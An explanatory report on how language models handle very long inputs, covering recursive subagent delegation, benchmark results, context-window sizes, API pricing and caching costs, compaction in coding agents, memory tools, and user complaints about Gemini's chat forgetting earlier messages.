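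The single agent relied on keyword searches instead of reading the transcripts through, so these scores don't compare divided reading with a single pass. It learned to search during training, when its window of 32,000 tokens was too small for any of the transcripts, and it still did so in the test, where its window was large enough to hold the text. The recursive agent read the text through its subagents and took 14 times as long. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, had scored 0.37 in Bertsch and colleagues' tests by reading the transcripts whole.

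### Two tools and a limit of 8,000 tokens

Sandlund removed nearly everything from the scaffold except the ability to delegate. The model can read the document only through a tool that returns the tokens between two chosen positions. A second tool starts a fresh copy of the model on a written subtask and returns only the copy's final answer. Each agent has 8,000 tokens for its instructions, reading, reasoning and replies. The model has no programming environment, so it can't rely on code.

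Models not trained to divide their input used these tools poorly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the entire document in one context, even when told it would not fit, and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a subagent. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document sensibly but far too often. It used up $300 on a test of 100 questions and counted too many items.

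Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on worked examples of three ways to divide a task:

- In a tree, each agent gives half of its range to each of two subagents, and the agents at the bottom read the text. This suits counting and searching, where order doesn't matter.
- In a sequence, an agent reads the next stretch, updates a running result and hands the rest of the document to a new agent. The model needs this to find, say, the longest run of consecutive late deliveries.
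- Delegation also handles the edges. An agent is responsible for every item that starts in its range, and it reads another 200 tokens at a time until the last item is complete. No sentence is then cut in half or counted twice.

One training question is how many sections of a document have more "named" than "unnamed" sentences, where a named sentence contains a proper noun. Suppose the document has 16,000 tokens and three sections, and each reader takes 4,000 tokens. The table shows what each agent returns, with named sentences first.

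| Agent | Tokens | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0–4,000 | 60, 50 | 20, 35 | – |
| Reader B | 4,000–8,000 | – | 90, 60 | – |
| Parent of A and B | 0–8,000 | 60, 50 | 110, 95 | – |
| Reader C | 8,000–12,000 | – | – | 70, 90 |
| Reader D | 12,000–16,000 | – | – | 80, 75 |
| Parent of C and D | 8,000–16,000 | – | – | 150, 165 |

The root combines the two parents' tallies and finds that named sentences are the more common kind in sections 1 and 2, so the answer is 2. The difficult part is choosing, at the start, what the readers should report. If they reported only which kind was more common, A and B would give different answers for section 2, and no parent could resolve the difference. The root's instructions must therefore require both counts for every section, and its subagents must pass that requirement down unchanged.

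For a document of 320,000 tokens, the same halving would need seven levels and 128 readers. Sandlund trained the model only on documents of 4,000 to 14,000 tokens. The table compares the trained model with GPT-5.4 and the original Qwen model, which both read the whole document in one call.

| Test and system | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
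| *Oolong*, trained Qwen | 0.606 | 0.540 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| *Oolong*, GPT-5.4 | 0.718 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| *Oolong*, original Qwen | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.388 | – | – | – |
| RULER, trained Qwen | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| RULER, GPT-5.4 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.954 |

On *Oolong*'s synthetic lists, the small model starts well behind GPT-5.4 but nearly matches it at 320,000 tokens, mainly because GPT-5.4's accuracy falls more as the lists get longer. Sandlund concludes that the two are equally strong above 40,000 tokens, but with only 30 questions per length, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.18. Averaged over the three longest lengths, the scores are 0.498 and 0.525, which would also fit a real gap of several points in either direction. The result is still strong for a model that activates only 3 billion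 parameters per token and never processes more than 8,000 tokens at once.

Sandlund did not train on either benchmark, but the training tasks are similar in structure to the benchmarks' tasks. They include lists of items to label and count, planted sentences to find, chains of variable assignments and word lists. The scores therefore show that the model can apply a learned way of dividing its input to longer documents and new subjects, but not that it could invent one for an unfamiliar kind of task, and Sandlund doesn't claim that it could.

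### Where the tree loses information

On the RULER benchmark, the trained model found every planted item at every length, but its score on finding the most common words in a long list fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. If that score had stayed at 1.00, the model's RULER average at 320,000 tokens would have been 0.921 instead of 0.858.

This happens because the readers leave out some of their counts. A complete tally of a long word list would not fit in an agent's limit, so each agent returns only the words it has seen most often. Suppose a common word appears 30 times in the document. With four readers, each sees it seven or eight times, enough to distinguish it from the filler. With 128 readers, most never see it and the rest usually see it once, so they drop it along with the rare words, and the parents can't recover the missing counts.

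A scaffold that can run code would count the words exactly with a few lines of Python, so the failure comes partly from Sandlund's decision to leave code out. When counting the items requires judgement, code can't do it directly, but it could still store and add up the readers' full tallies, so no agent would have to shorten them.

Scores on following chains of variable assignments also fell, from 1.00 to 0.64. Agents must work on this task in sequence, so errors build up from one agent to the next. With 4,000 tokens per agent, an input of 320,000 tokens takes 80 agents in a row. RULER had only five questions per task at each length, so the exact scores are uncertain.

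After training the model on worked examples, Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning in which another model judged the subagents, as in Gandhi and colleagues' method. Results varied widely, and the model settled on simpler strategies that did worse. He suspects the method needs more computing power and a comparison between similar subtasks. He did not measure costs, though the work grows only in proportion to the document's length and the agents in a tree can run in parallel.

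### Inputs longer than those in training

All of these trained systems worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, from about three times as long for Gandhi and colleagues' agent to nearly 60 times for MemAgent. A model that reads a longer text in a single pass has to handle unfamiliar distances between tokens and spread its attention over more of them. Dividing the input keeps each call about as long as in training, so only the number of calls grows.

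In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues tested this advantage without long documents. Their theory predicts that a model that sees everything can learn shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems. They trained two small six-layer models to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For add(square(double(2)), 1), the steps give 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7.

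Both models learned from the same worked solutions. One was given a record of every step so far, while the other was given only the subproblem it was solving and the answers to the subproblems it had called. No training record was longer than 595 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on new expressions.

| Length of the record, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Separate contexts | Full record |
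|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The two models perform equally well on lengths seen in training. At twice that length, the accuracy of the model with the full record is close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit. The other model's accuracy falls only on the longest records, where some subproblems are longer than any in training.

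Yang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts were responsible by planting one in the training data, where the result of a deeply nested step always equalled the final answer. Both models were perfect on such data. When the two values no longer matched, the model with separate contexts got 87.3% right and the other got 7.0%. The weaker model gave the nested step's result in 92.7% of cases, so it had learned to copy that value instead of calculating the answer.

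The experiment is good evidence that hiding irrelevant text can improve what a model learns, apart from any benefit of shortening the input. But each subproblem in an expression can be understood on its own, unlike a message such as "same problem as last week", and the training data already showed the correct way to split each expression.

### Training for a longer window

Training also improves models that read the whole input at once. In Yu and colleagues' results, the version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for million-token inputs scored 37.5 at 224,000 tokens, compared with 21.9 for the ordinary version. For the 7B models, the scores were 33.6 and 13.3. Both million-token versions scored zero at 896,000 tokens. But these models date from early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra now loses little accuracy on MRCR up to a million tokens. MemAgent's large lead over Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence of how it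 would compare with the best current long-context models.

Some large models are now trained to delegate too. Kimi K2.5 learned to call subagents in parallel through reinforcement learning, though only the main agent was trained. The gains on long inputs described above were measured on models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, mostly on synthetic tasks. Larger models may need less training to divide their input well, or may need to divide it less often.

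A fair test would give one model equal training in both methods. Gandhi and colleagues came closest with their crafting game, in which an item may require other items that the agent has to make first. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks of medium difficulty, once as a single agent and once as a recursive one, and gave both agents context windows large enough for every task. The recursive agent solved 96% of the test tasks and the single agent 73%. On tasks harder than those in training, the recursive agent solved 88% and the single agent 20%.

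On hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took more steps (694 versus 252) but less time (73 seconds versus 180), because most of its subagents ran at the same time. The game suits recursion unusually well, since its recipes show exactly how to divide each task. It also tests long histories of actions, so the results don't show which kind of training would help more with a long document.

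## What deployed products do and charge

Companies that sell language models know more about how people use long inputs than any outside researcher does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell both models with large context windows and systems that keep those windows from filling up. Their products are good evidence of what they can provide at a price customers accept, but weaker evidence of which approach is more accurate, because the companies earn money from both long prompts and agents and publish few of the internal tests behind their choices.

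Figures on use are also hard to interpret. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rise to agents. But agents resend their history at every step (Oz, *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*), so the number of tasks may have grown much more slowly than the number of tokens.

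### Window sizes since 2024

Many leading models now accept about a million tokens, half the limit of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. sourc-dev's *Largest Context Window* lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 2 million tokens, Claude 3 Opus at 200,000 and GPT-4 Turbo at 128,000. Most of the growth since then has come from other developers catching up with Google.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had a context window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the same figure for the current model. Reserving 128,000 of those tokens for output leaves at most 922,000 for the prompt.

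Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same limit, according to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*. The open-weight models DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also accept up to about a million tokens.

Memory alone doesn't explain why so many developers have settled on this size. The cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes only 0.89 GB per million tokens, so a 10-million-token cache would fit on one GPU. Developers may have stopped there because accuracy falls on longer inputs, because training on them is expensive, or because few customers would pay for them. We can't tell from window sizes which reason matters most.

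### Prices for long and cached prompts

The table gives list prices per million tokens. The first three models are the current ones, and the last two show how prices have changed during 2026.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cached price as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 5% |
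| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | 10% |

The current prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1, when a promotion ended. Open-weight models have no single price, because any company can host them.

Rereading cached text has become much cheaper relative to reading new text. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that a memory store becomes cheaper than rereading cached text at the tenth question, assuming that cached text costs about a tenth as much as new text. With the steeper discounts, it would take more questions for the memory store to become cheaper.

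The discount covers only the part of a prompt that matches an earlier prompt from the beginning, so it helps to put the documents first and the question last. Storing the text also costs extra. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to cache text for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (August 2026) lists storage at 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Google also charges by the hour for some models, including $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

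All three companies have at some point charged more per token for long prompts, which take more computation per token to serve. In October 2025, Anthropic charged higher rates for every token in a request that exceeded 200,000 tokens. It dropped this surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Drops Long-Context Pricing*, and Anthropic's August price list has the same per-token rates at any length for the newer models. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, but Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon costs the same per token at any length.

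It is less clear whether OpenAI still charges more for long prompts. In September, it listed separate prices for short and long prompts, while its November list has one price per model. The November list may leave out the surcharge, though. TrustList, a software directory, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much for input and cached text, and one and a half times as much for output, when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. OpenAI's own page for GPT-6 Astra has the same threshold, even though the November list shows a single price for that model too.

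If the surcharge is still in effect, it applies to the whole request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens would cost $2.18 and a slightly longer one would cost $4.35. An agent that keeps each call below that threshold avoids the surcharge.

A company that charges a flat price can make a smaller profit on long prompts, or a loss, and recover the money on the far more common short ones. A flat price is therefore not proof that long prompts have become as cheap to serve as short ones.

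### The cost of 100 questions about 800,000 tokens

Suppose a law firm wants to ask 100 questions about a collection of 800,000 tokens. It can send the whole collection each time, send it once and reuse the cached copy, or have an agent search the files and read 60,000 tokens per question. For Claude Fable 5.2, assume the same million-token window and cache-storage multiples as Fable 5.1. The input costs are then:

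- Full prompt without caching: 100 × 0.8 × $8 = $640.
- Full prompt with caching: the first question costs 0.8 × $10 = $8, and each of the other 99 costs 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.16, which makes $23.84 in total.
- Agent: 100 × 0.06 × $8 = $48.

Without caching, the agent costs less than a tenth as much as the full prompt, but with caching it costs twice as much. The next table adds GPT-6.2 Astra, with and without the surcharge.

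| Method | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, no surcharge | GPT-6.2 Astra, surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no caching | $640 | $640 | $1,280 |
| Full prompt, cached | $24 | $40 | $79 |
| Agent | $48 | $48 | $48 |
| Cached prompt is cheaper than the agent from | question 25 | question 49 | never |

With the surcharge, rereading the cached collection costs $0.64 per question, compared with $0.48 for the agent, so the agent stays cheaper however many questions the firm asks.

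These totals assume that each question arrives before the cache expires. If the firm asks 20 questions on each of five days, it has to store the collection five times. With Fable 5.2, the cached prompt then costs $55, and the agent is once again cheaper. If the cache expires before every question, caching costs $800, which is more than not caching.

The estimate of the agent's cost is also too low if the agent reads in several steps, because each step's input includes everything it has read so far. If it reads 6,000 new tokens in each of ten steps, the calls contain 330,000 input tokens in total, of which 270,000 are repeated. On Fable 5.2, 100 such questions cost about $65 with caching and $264 without it. Agents usually write more as well. In one of Belcak and colleagues' tests, they wrote about 3,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 500 for a single pass. At $40 per million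 output tokens, 100 questions add $12 for the agent and at most $2 for the single pass. With caching, the totals are then about $77 for the agent and $26 for a single pass over the cached prompt.

The agent reads only 7.5% of the collection for each question. That may be enough to find a clause in a contract, but it is too little to count every contract that contains such a clause. For counting, a program could send the whole collection in short pieces to a cheap model. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens on OpenAI's September price list, so reading all 800,000 tokens would cost $0.08 per question, half the price of rereading the cached copy with Fable 5.2. This works only if the cheap model judges each piece accurately and each piece makes sense on its own.

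### Compaction in coding agents

The companies' own coding agents don't rely on the full window. OpenAI's Codex automatically summarizes the conversation when the window fills, as Vaughan (2026) describes in *GPT-6 Astra Arrives*. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI also condense long sessions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, to keep working across several windows in this way, and the software company Cursor trained its Composer model to summarize its history.

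Vaughan's examples of details lost in compaction include the exact error message from three compactions ago and the reason for abandoning an approach. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can omit why a fix failed.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative in which Codex keeps notes from one window to the next. According to InfoQ (2026), earlier windows also remain searchable, and the feature is experimental. The feature is similar to the searchable log that Fox and colleagues tested on games.

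One pair of results suggests that a model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold, which uses compaction and preserves the model's reasoning between calls, and 62.7% with the default scaffold. The run with OpenAI's scaffold also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Because OpenAI's scaffold has both features, the comparison doesn't show how much compaction contributed.

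Cheap caching has given agents less financial reason to compact their history early. Suppose an agent replaces a cached history of 200,000 tokens with a summary of 10,000. On Fable 5.2, writing the summary costs $0.40 and caching it costs another $0.10. Each later step then saves $0.038 by not rereading 190,000 cached tokens, so the summary pays for itself after 14 steps. At Fable 5's prices, it would have done so after four. An agent may still need compaction to stay within its window or to avoid context rot.

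### Memory tools

Some products let the model keep files between sessions. Anthropic announced such a memory tool in September 2025. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent memory*, Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a special directory. Claude requests each operation, and the developer's program carries it out and decides where to store the data.

Anthropic reported that this memory tool, combined with automatic deletion of old tool results, improved performance by 39% over a baseline on an internal test of search agents. Deletion alone improved it by 29%. If both are relative gains over the same baseline, adding the memory tool improved the score by only about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). Most of the gain therefore came from removing old text, which fits Lindenbauer and colleagues' results for masking.

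Rijo's account doesn't include the baseline agent's score, so a 39% relative gain could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or from 60 to 83. It also doesn't describe what that agent did when its context window filled up. If the agent sometimes ran out of space and stopped, part of the gain came from finishing those tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the test.

Stored memories also take up space in the window. Claude Code loads the index of its automatic notes at the start of every session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, which is at most about 6,000 tokens at four characters per token. The agent has to open other files to see the rest.

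Cloud companies sell memory stores that work more like Mem0. Amazon's AgentCore Memory extracts facts, preferences and summaries from conversations, and by default it keeps the original events for 30 days. After that, an assistant built on it may have only the extracts, with the losses that An measured. Cloudflare's Agent Memory, which entered private testing in April 2026, extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks. It runs five kinds of search at once and merges the results, which can help when a question and a stored fact share no words.

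Consumer assistants use both explicit and automatic memory. ChatGPT keeps details that a user asks it to remember, and since April 2025 it can also draw on all past conversations. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and lets users edit a summary of it, for example to correct an old address that the system failed to update.

### Subagents

The newest models can also divide work among many copies. Anthropic says that in its testing, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. If a thousand subagents each read 60,000 tokens, together they would read 60 million, or 60 times a million-token window. At Fable 5.2's price for new input, that reading alone would cost $480. Anthropic gives no score for a single agent doing the same work, so its claim doesn't show how much the additional agents improve the result.

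OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra was trained to split work among subagents that run in parallel. Kimi K2.5's "agent swarm" also comes from such training. OpenAI's guide warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a developer wants and suggests an instruction to encourage it. Sandlund saw the opposite problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which divided documents far too often. Companies evidently consider the skill worth training, but the right amount of delegation still varies with the model and the task.

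Most of these products are built for long tasks, such as days of programming, where several agents can save time even if every file fits in one context window. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence about the best way to answer a question about one very long document.

### Complaints about Gemini's chat

An app can send a model less of a conversation than the model's context window can hold. Google advertises a window of up to a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans. In June 2026, Simons reported in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* that users complained the Gemini chat forgot earlier instructions and code long before that limit.

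One user on X said the chat could take in a huge file with the first message, but its memory of the conversation then dropped to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Users on Reddit had raised the same problem a month earlier. Simons asked Google about the discrepancy but had received no answer when the article appeared.

The 16,000-token figure is a user's estimate, and outsiders can't see what the app sends to the model. Context rot could also make a model overlook an instruction that is still in its window. But some users said AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, gave them the full window. If they are right, the chat app is the more likely cause, perhaps because it drops or summarizes older messages.

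Google would have a financial reason to do this. At its list prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, rereading an 800,000-token conversation costs $3.20 per message, or $0.32 plus storage fees if the conversation is cached. Google's own costs are presumably lower, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long the conversation gets, while a developer pays for every token.
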